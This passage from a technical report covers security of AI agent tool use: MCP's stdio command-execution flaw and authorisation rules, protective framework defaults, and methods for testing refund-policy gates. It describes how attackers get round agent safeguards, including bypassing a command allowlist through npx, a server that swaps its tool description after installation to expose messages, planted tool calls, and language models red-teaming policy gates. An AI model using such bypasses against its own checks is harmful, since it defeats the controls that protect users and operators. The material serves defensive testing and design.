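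Anthropic's position is harder to document. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, whose author promotes his own gateway, quotes a reply in which Anthropic calls the behaviour an explicit part of stdio and "a secure default". But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected", and that the fuller account came from OX Security.

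Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains why the development kit doesn't try to protect the client and server from each other. The two may run with equal privileges on one machine. A malicious server can already run code because the client has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server. According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, supporters also defend this choice because they want a universal standard that doesn't restrict what developers can run, and LangChain makes application authors responsible for checking input.

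The policy's reasoning works for the client and the server, but in OX Security's cases the attack came from a website's user or from text that a coding agent had read. Whether that counts as a flaw in MCP or in the applications is partly a question of definition. The kit falls short of CISA's standard because a developer can write the dangerous line without taking any deliberate step, and a reviewer could mistake it for the safe one.

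The fix is less clear. OX Security suggested a setting named `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, but the kit receives only a string, which doesn't show whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Every application would have to use the setting, even those with fixed commands, so it would not distinguish the risky applications from the safe ones.

A list of permitted commands isn't enough either. The agent builder Flowise had one and also stripped special characters, but OX Security got past both with `npx`, a permitted program that will run any command given after its `-c` option. llmist's *MCP Security* describes a framework with a stricter default, which starts a local server only if its program is one of eight or the developer has marked it `trust: true`. The eight include `npx` and `python`, so the same trick should work unless llmist also checks the arguments. OX Security's strongest proposal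 was to run only commands declared in a manifest. If the manifest fixes the arguments as well as the program, an attacker can't supply either.

Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. In July 2026, the project's policy still stated that stdio "is not a sandbox" and left isolation to whoever deploys the server. MCP's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact, unshortened command and get approval first, but it only recommends a sandbox. The project also lists isolation of stdio programs as a subject for one of its working groups, so the default may change.

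### Five versions of MCP's authorisation rules

The first version of MCP had no authorisation framework. Model Context Protocol (2025) added one in March 2025, based on OAuth 2.1, a standard by which a program gets limited access to a service on a user's behalf. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which gives the program a token to send with each request. The project's lists of changes for June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, together with an account by the Agentic AI Foundation, give the later steps:

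| Version | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework yet |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 framework |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Clients can get permissions in stages, and have another way to find the authorisation server |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply names one; MCP drops sessions |

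The June 2025 change stops the operator of one server from using an agent's token at another. Suppose the shop's agent uses a payment server and a free weather server. If one token worked at both, whoever ran the weather server could take the token from a request and use it to issue refunds. A token issued for the weather server won't work at the payment server, provided the payment server checks which server the token was issued for.

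Even so, a server can follow the current version and let anyone in. The table combines Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) with the advice on best practices:

| Measure | Status in the July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Having any authorisation | Optional |
| Following the OAuth rules, if a web-based server supports authorisation | Recommended |
| Following the OAuth rules on a stdio server | Advised against; credentials come from the machine's environment |
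| Checking that a token was issued for this server, if the server uses tokens | Required |
| Passing a client's token on to another service | Forbidden |
| Asking only for the permissions needed | Recommended |
| Running a local server in a sandbox | Recommended |

The rule for stdio servers leaves their credentials where an agent with a shell can often read them.

A server still needs a policy check when a client presents a valid token. OAuth expresses permissions as scopes, which are names such as `files:write`. Model Context Protocol allows the required scope to depend on a call's arguments, so the shop's server could demand a special scope for refunds above 100 pounds. But the token would then cover every large refund until it expired, whereas the shop's staff approve one refund at a time. Clients are also supposed to ask for their earlier scopes again whenever they request a new one,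 so a token tends to accumulate permissions during a long task.

Removing sessions created another risk. A server that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket's contents, now gives the client a label called a state handle. The client sends the handle back as an ordinary tool argument, so the model can fill it in. This resembles the namespace field in Strands' memory tools, which let one customer reach another's memories. Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat a handle as proof of identity and recommends tying each handle to the logged-in user. A server without authorisation has no logged-in user to tie the handle to, so anyone who learns the handle can use the basket.

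### Why many servers are behind

The July 2026 version of MCP was the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and the protocol was less than two years old. The Agentic AI Foundation expects servers that only look things up to need modest updates, and those that depend on sessions, browser state or long-running jobs to need a broader redesign. Deprecated features stay for at least twelve months, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains, so the work isn't immediately urgent. However, the NSA pointed out in May 2026 that many popular servers were no longer maintained.

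Outdated guides also slow things down. Most published guides still describe a client registration method that the July version deprecates, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells identity software. WorkOS also reports that many servers still don't check whom a token was issued for, more than a year after the June 2025 version. WorkOS has an interest in making authorisation look difficult, but the NSA, which has no commercial interest, wrote that many implementations leave out authentication entirely. Those that include it often don't distinguish users who may read from users who may delete.

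Hyrax (2026), another vendor, reports that 91.5% of servers lack MCP's authorisation layer. The same article calls OAuth mandatory for web-based servers, which contradicts the specification, so its figure is weak evidence for any claim more precise than "most servers".

Access can also be too broad when a server does handle credentials. The NSA found that users of GitHub's MCP server grant it blanket access, which may cover both public and private repositories. A malicious tool could then copy private code into a public repository without the user's knowledge. Limiting access to one repository by default would have contained this, but the user would have had to respond to a prompt whenever the agent needed another.

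### Which guidance is binding

Most guidance on agent tools is voluntary. The strictest wording is in the MCP specification, which marks some items "must" and others "should". Even a "must" binds only developers who want to claim compliance, and many of the rules apply only to servers that support authorisation, which is optional.

In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, it tells organisations to build in security controls from the outset and begin with lower-risk tasks. That is sensible advice for an organisation adopting an agent, but such an organisation can't change the defaults a framework ships with. The NSA's guidance addresses both adopters and developers. It tells organisations to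 choose maintained servers and apply their strictest code review to them, and it calls for clearer protocol specifications and more careful implementation.

Industry groups have mostly produced lists of risks. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) lists threat categories such as missing access control and poor network isolation. OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking common software flaws, includes weaknesses in tool use in its Agentic Top 10 for 2026, according to Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in*. Such lists help developers decide what to look for, but they don't set rules that a framework can comply with. AWS's guidance is more specific and tells customers to authorise tool calls outside the prompt, but it is still advice.

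The binding rules could usefully make an approval expire when a tool changes. The NSA notes that a server that a user already trusts can often gain new capabilities without asking again. Researchers demonstrated the danger with an agent connected to WhatsApp. Their malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, and the client then exposed the user's messages.

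### Defaults a framework could ship

A protective default needs a way out, or developers will avoid the framework. The way out should be easy to find in a code review. An imaginary framework might behave like this:

```python
Agent(tools=[issue_refund])                                # won't start: no policy
Agent(tools=[issue_refund], policy=shop_policy)            # normal use
Agent(tools=[issue_refund], dangerously_skip_policy=True)  # unchecked, warns at every start
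```

Anyone can find out whether the shop's refunds are unchecked by searching its code for one setting, whereas in the frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited, they would have to notice that a check was missing.

| Default | What it costs developers |
|---|---|
| A tool without a policy doesn't run | They have to write a rule before the first demo works |
| The runtime ignores tool calls in any history that it didn't store itself | Applications that keep their history elsewhere need changes |
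| Approvals need a signature | They have to manage a secret, and changing it cancels waiting approvals |
| Local servers start only from a list of complete commands | Users can't add a server from a settings page |
| Local servers run in a sandbox | Some fail until the developer grants them access, and each operating system needs its own sandbox |
| Web-based servers refuse callers without a token | Even a weather server needs an authorisation server or a marked exception |
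| A changed tool description waits for approval | Somebody has to review updates from every server |
| Each call needs an authorisation record on disk | Calls take slightly longer and stop when the disk is full |

Ignoring stray tool calls should be the easiest of these changes, because most applications have no reason to accept them. Requiring a policy would probably meet the most resistance, since developers often choose a framework by how quickly they can get its tutorial working. Ready-made policies would help, and CISA recommends secure configuration templates. A template for a support agent could permit order look-ups and refuse all payments until the shop enters a limit.

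## Testing for bypasses and for failures that let calls through

The refund service may still pay a refund it should refuse, even with a policy check, an approval store and an audit log switched on. The shop can check for this by testing a copy of the service connected to a fake payment provider, a small program that moves no money but keeps its own list of every payment instruction it receives.

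### Looking at the payment instead of the reply

The obvious way to test a refusal is to send a bad request and look for "refused" in the reply. But the service might pay, hit an error and report the error as a refusal. It might also refuse the request but leave it in the queue for the retry job, which pays it overnight. The test therefore has to run those later jobs and compare the provider's list before and after:

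```python
def test_refund_above_500_pounds():
    before = fake_provider.payments()
    reply = refund_service.request("C-1042", 60000, session)
    run_retry_job()
    run_nightly_batch()
    assert reply == "refused"
    assert fake_provider.payments() == before    # the line that matters
```

Commey checked all 74 attacks on Zero-Trust Agent Cells in this way. Every secret in the test environment was a unique string, and the local programs standing in for outside services recorded each request in full. After an attack, a separate program looked for the string in those records, for changed files outside the project or for a new commit in the project's history. Some attacks leave a file that does harm only when another tool runs it. For most of these, the checking program then ran the tool outside the sandbox, as a developer would.

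A test can also pass because the attack was broken. Commey checked for this by including a configuration with no defences, where every attack succeeded. If the test equipment fails, for example because a stand-in service doesn't start, the trial counts as invalid, and the analysis won't produce results until someone fixes the problem.

In Jing's tests on Windows, five of the 94 disguised commands took effect in the real sandbox. Counting the other 89 as blocked would overstate what the sandbox stopped, because it refused only 61. Of the remaining 28, the agent itself declined five, 10 couldn't run in the test set-up, 11 ran without any effect and two were inconclusive.

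The shop should run each refusal test once with the policy check turned off and confirm that the fake provider records the payment. These runs need a copy of the system that can't reach anything real. When Jing first tried running commands without the sandbox, two of them reached the live installation through a network path and deleted a protected file. A check after each case caught the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

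### Refusal tests

These come first because they need only the policy check and the fake provider. Each one sends a single request:

| Request | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| A tool that the policy doesn't name | No payment, and a refusal in the log |
| 60 pounds to an unverified account | No payment, and a refusal in the log |
| An account number with an added space or a look-alike letter | No payment |
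| A negative, missing or non-numeric amount | No payment |
| A valid refund with an extra argument that the policy doesn't name | No payment |
| 100 pounds to a verified account | One payment of 10,000 pence |
| 100.01 pounds to the same account | No payment, and a request waiting for staff |

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed requests of this kind, including altered tool names, wrong data types, odd amounts and missing idempotency keys. These requests exposed the not-a-number bug, and the repaired version allowed none of them.

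Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model, GLM-5.2, try to get an unauthorised call past ScopeGate. The model had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised requests. Of the other tries, nine were malformed and two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate check, ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

The last two rows of the table matter because a service that refuses everything would pass all the others. One of Jing's defects was an undefined variable that made two parts of the policy gate crash every time. The program turned each crash into a refusal, so the broken gate appeared stricter than a working one. Agenra's analysis tool reports a policy as "vacuous" instead of safe if it finds no forbidden action but also no way to complete the task.

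### Trying every route to a refund

The next step is to list every way that money could leave the shop's account, then try each one. The list for refunds would include:

- the `issue_refund` tool
- the refund service, called by another program
- the retry job and the nightly batch
- a tool that marks orders as returned
- a shell with an old payment key
- a browser signed in to the provider's website
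- a tool call planted in the conversation history
- a session that resumes after a crash

The tester attempts a forbidden refund by each route, using a different amount each time, such as £600.01 from the tool, £600.02 from the retry job and £600.06 with the old payment key. The test passes if none of these amounts appears in the provider's list. If £600.06 appears, the old payment key still works.

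The retry job and the nightly batch also need a test with a permitted refund, which should produce one payment and both log records. A refund attempted through the shell or the browser should fail even if it is permitted, because the agent shouldn't have a key or a signed-in session.

A coding agent has too many routes to list by hand, since a program can copy a file in dozens of ways. Sistla and colleagues generate them automatically to test Tether. Their test program, a fuzzer, creates a random series of file operations and determines whether the policy should allow it. It then writes a script that performs each step by a randomly chosen method, runs the script under Tether and compares Tether's decision with the correct one.

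In another test, a language model tried to bypass Tether in 10 tasks. This exposed gaps such as a failure to track hard links, which are second names for the same file. The model's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. Each fix closed a known gap, so the fall is good evidence that the later versions are better than the first. It's weaker evidence that no gaps remain, because the same 10 tasks guided the fixes.

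### Matching every payment to a record

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a test that can reveal a bypass route that testers have not listed and so cannot try. The paper concerns skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, but the test works for any tool. The tester records the state of the world before and after a run and lists the changes. Every change must match a log record of an approved action that succeeded, and every such record must match a change.

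Suppose a test run ends with these two lists:

| Provider's list | Outcome records in the log | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pounds to C-1042 | 60 pounds to C-1042 | Nothing |
| 90 pounds to C-2210 | None | A payment bypassed the service, or the log lost its record |
| None | 45 pounds to C-1042, paid | Someone forged the record, or the payment failed silently |
| 30 pounds to C-7000 | 30 pounds to C-2210 | The money went to the wrong account |

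The counts must match too, so two identical payments need two records. A test that only looked up each log record in the provider's list would miss the 90 pounds, and one that only looked up each entry from the provider's list in the log would miss the 45 pounds.

Metere compares only the type of action and its target, so a payment of 600 pounds to C-1042 would match a record of 60 pounds to C-1042. The provider's list includes amounts, so the shop should compare those and the idempotency keys too. As Metere acknowledges, the test also misses an agent that reads data and leaks it, because reading changes nothing. And if a staff member issues a refund by hand during the run, the test can't show whether they or the agent made the payment.

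In 27,000 simulated runs, 21,600 of which contained a deliberate fault, the test missed no faults and raised no false alarms. The faults were of only four kinds, and each made the two lists differ, so a correct comparison was bound to find them.

A second experiment used requests written by ten families of language models. Metere's company makes open-source software that combines this test with a scanner for sensitive data. The software blocked 76.3% of the 4,816 adversarial requests and none of the legitimate ones. Metere reports that it caught every request that contained a real fault, but that figure leaves out requests whose action and target looked harmless, and the test can't detect harmful content sent to an approved target.

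### Fault injection

In fault injection, the tester deliberately breaks one part of the system and then sends a refund that would normally go through. The tester also has to confirm that the part is really broken:

| Fault | How to confirm it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write to the log | A direct write to the log fails | No payment |
| A log write never finishes | A direct write is still waiting after the time limit | No payment, and a refusal within the time limit |
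| The policy file is missing or damaged | The test reads the file and fails | The service doesn't start |
| The policy service sends "allow" too late | The policy service's own log contains the late answer | No payment, then or later |
| The provider pays but the connection drops | The provider's list contains the payment | Still one payment after the retry job has run |
| The log fails just after the payment | The outcome record is missing | One payment, an alarm, and a refusal of the next request |

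The tester should also stop the service at each point between the policy decision and the outcome record, restart it, and check that the provider has paid at most once.

Jing's benchmark includes deliberate faults such as missing policies, malformed requests and a log that the system can't write to. The system failed closed in 87.5% of these cases. If that rate covers all 32 cases, the system failed to refuse in four of them.

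Jing's main text doesn't identify those four, which makes the rate hard to interpret, because ignoring a malformed optional field is much less worrying than running commands without a policy. Anyone publishing such a rate should list the cases that failed. The shop should aim for 100%, because it can choose the faults and every one in the table will probably happen eventually.

The measured rate once dropped to 81.2%, although the system had not become less safe. Jing had changed how the program wrote its files, and one of the injected faults no longer affected the new code. In those cases the system presumably carried on as normal, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to close. When Jing extended the fault to the new code, the rate returned to 87.5%.

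The same mistake can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the shop tests whether small refunds continue when the central log is down and the spool is working. If the test doesn't take the log down, the refunds go through and the test passes without using the spool. The middle column of the table is meant to catch this mistake.

The team should also decide in advance how to score a test that never finishes. When Tether's tracing times out, Sistla and colleagues count the run as one that Tether allowed, which is the cautious choice for a security test.

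### Replayed and altered approvals

The approval tests start with a genuine approval for the 240-pound coffee machine. Each test changes one thing and then presents the approval:

| What changes after staff approve | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| The amount, account, order or customer in the request | No payment, and the approval remains unused |
| The bank details behind C-1042 | No payment |
| The policy, which now forbids refunds to this account | No payment |
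| The approval expires | No payment |
| The agent sends the approved request a second time | One payment in total |
| Fifty copies of the approved request arrive together | One payment in total |
| Nothing | One payment of 24,000 pence |

A test for reusable approvals has to use up an approval and then present it again. Jing's benchmark did not reveal at first that approvals were reusable, because the system recorded an ordinary verdict and the case looked like a pass. The defect was found only when a test presented a used approval a second time.

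The test with fifty copies needs many repetitions because the result depends on timing. Commey repeatedly tested a similar race, in which a program swaps one folder for another after the check but before the broker opens the file. The swap succeeded in all 10 trials with both relevant protections removed, and failed in all 10 with either one in place.

### Load on the log

A log can pass every test above and still lose records when several programs write at once, as Jing's did. To test for this, the shop can have eight programs each send 1,000 small permitted refunds at the same time. The log should contain exactly 8,000 authorisation records and 8,000 outcome records. Every line should be readable, the hash chain should be valid and the payments should match the provider's list.

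The test should also run long enough to show how much the system slows down as the log grows. Jing measured this in runs of up to 24 hours:

| Version | Added delay per 10,000 log lines |
|---|---|
| Original system, original test program | 50.0 milliseconds |
| Improved system, original test program | 25.1 milliseconds |
| Improved system, corrected test program | 4.6 milliseconds |

Much of the remaining delay after the improvement came from the test program, which read the whole log to find the last record. A team that didn't correct for this might have spent weeks optimising the wrong program. The final run lasted only six hours, so these figures don't divide the delay exactly between the two causes.

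### Removing one defence at a time

A passed test doesn't show which defence stopped the attack. Commey investigated this with 14 ablations, each a version of the system with one defence or two overlapping defences removed. Removing human approval let 18 more attacks succeed, the largest effect of removing any single defence. Two protections overlap against the folder swap. Removing either alone made no difference, so a tester who removed only one at a time might have concluded that neither was needed.

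The shop can do the same with its own tests. If it removes the 500-pound ceiling, the test for a 600-pound refund should fail. If every test still passes, the team needs to find out whether another defence also stops that refund or whether no test covers the ceiling.

Small errors in the policy deserve the same treatment. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic changes to Agenra policies and analysed each result:

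| Effect of the change | Policies |
|---|---|
| Allowed a forbidden action | 5 |
| Broke a legitimate task | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| No change in the verdict | 31 |
| Agenra rejected the policy as invalid | 7 |

The researchers confirmed each forbidden action by carrying it out with the real tools. For the shop, an equivalent change would be adding a zero to the ceiling or deleting an account from the verified list. Someone should review every change that doesn't make a test fail, because it may be harmless or may reveal a missing test.

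### What zero failures means

ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 fixed requests. Suppose for a moment that these were random trials, each with the same probability p of getting through. The chance that all 48 would fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 48 times. The highest value of p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is:

```
(1 − p)^48 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06
```

A gate that let through about 6% of such requests would therefore still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. The same calculation applies to the other results:

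| Result | Highest true rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 legitimate calls refused | 26% |
| 0 of 29 adaptive attempts allowed | 10% |
| 0 of 48 fixed attempts allowed | 6% |
| 0 of 299 attempts allowed | 1% |

The first row is easy to overlook. On this evidence alone, ScopeGate could be refusing a quarter of legitimate calls.

But Mellafe Zuvic, who also wrote the gate, chose the 48 requests rather than drawing them at random, so they cover the mistakes that the author thought of. The 29 adaptive attempts weren't independent, because the model adjusted each one after the last refusal. A gate written in code also gives the same answer to the same request every time, so an attacker who finds one request that gets through can keep using it, however rare such requests are. Mellafe Zuvic accepts this and describes the results as "suite-bounded", meaning they apply only to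 these requests and this attacker.

More tests don't help if they repeat the same few ideas. Metere's simulation ran each of four faults 5,400 times, which gives a very narrow margin of error for those four but no information about any others. The shop would probably learn more from fifty attacks by people who didn't build the system than from another thousand variations on its own attacks.

While extending the test suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws that the existing attacks had not detected. Two were the flaws in approvals described earlier. In another, the rules distinguished capital from small letters when the agent created a file, but the editor that later opened the file did not. A fourth allowed part of a file's name to end up in the sandbox's rules and loosen them.

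One of the eight was a security setting that broke git's ordinary command for comparing versions of a file. The tests of normal work missed it because they used only the command's short summary form. Commey fixed all eight and added a test for each, so that a later change can't bring one back unnoticed.

Jing found four defects by running the benchmark: the crashing gate, the lost log records, the swapped script and the reusable approval. Design review revealed none of them. Jing concludes that security tests must execute real actions. That seems right, but review is still worth doing, because Commey found some flaws by reading code.

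### Scanning the code before it runs

A static scanner reads a program's code and settings without running them, so it can check every change before the change is deployed. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a static scanner for agents written in Python. The scanner finds tool functions by the markers that frameworks use to label them. Within each function, it traces whether outside input reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It also looks for exposed passwords and checks MCP settings for missing authentication, missing sandboxes and overly broad file access.

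On 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 and raised no false alarms. Part of the gap is expected because Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark around agent flaws, and 10 of the 42 were in MCP settings, which Semgrep's rules didn't cover. Agent Audit took less than a second to read 22,000 lines, so a team could run it on every change.

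The scanner doesn't follow data from one function into another. If the refund tool passes a customer's text to a helper function that runs it as a command, the scanner may miss the connection. It would probably also miss the retry job that called `issue_refund` without a policy check, because that job contains only an ordinary function call and no dangerous operation.

The shop can catch that kind of mistake with a rule of its own:

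```
fail the build if any file outside refund_service/ contains "provider.refund"
```

This takes a minute to write and would stop a colleague from adding a direct payment by accident. It wouldn't stop someone who gave the function another name or sent a web request straight to the provider, so the shop still needs to try each route.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof can cover every possible case, including those that nobody has tested. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of Tether's 24-rule policy in Lean. One is that no sequence of permitted actions can bring data labelled secret into the agent's working context. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them, because Lean checks every step.

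The proofs cover abstract actions such as "read" and "copy", but not the part of Tether that works out those actions from a program's system calls. The gaps that the fuzzer and the red-team model exposed were in this part. If Tether misses a copy, it still applies the policy correctly, but to an incomplete list of actions.

Agenra has a similar limitation. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool that performed more actions than it declared, and Agenra allowed it to perform a deletion. Agenra had applied its rules correctly to the tool's declaration, which omitted the deletion.

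The model behind a proof can also differ from the real application. Shivakumar and colleagues certified a change to the message quota in Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps. When they ran Dyad's own quota functions, they found that Dyad gives back the quota when a message fails and resets it after a set time. Their model did neither, so the certificate covers only successful messages sent one after another within a single period.

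If the shop proved its refund policy correct, it would still have to test the assumptions behind the proof:

| What the proof establishes | What it assumes | How to test the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The policy never allows more than 500 pounds | Every refund goes through the policy | Try each route |
| The agent never exceeds its refund quota | The service handles one call at a time | Send fifty requests together |
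| Refunds go only to verified accounts | The list contains the right bank accounts | Compare the list with customers' records |
| An approval pays for one refund | The refund tool makes one payment per call | Count the payments in the provider's list |

The assumption in the second row can stop being true as the shop grows. Agenra enforces it with a lock inside one running copy of the program. If the shop starts a second copy to handle the Christmas rush, each copy will have its own lock and probably its own count of the quota. The proof will still be valid, but the agent may be able to use the full quota twice.
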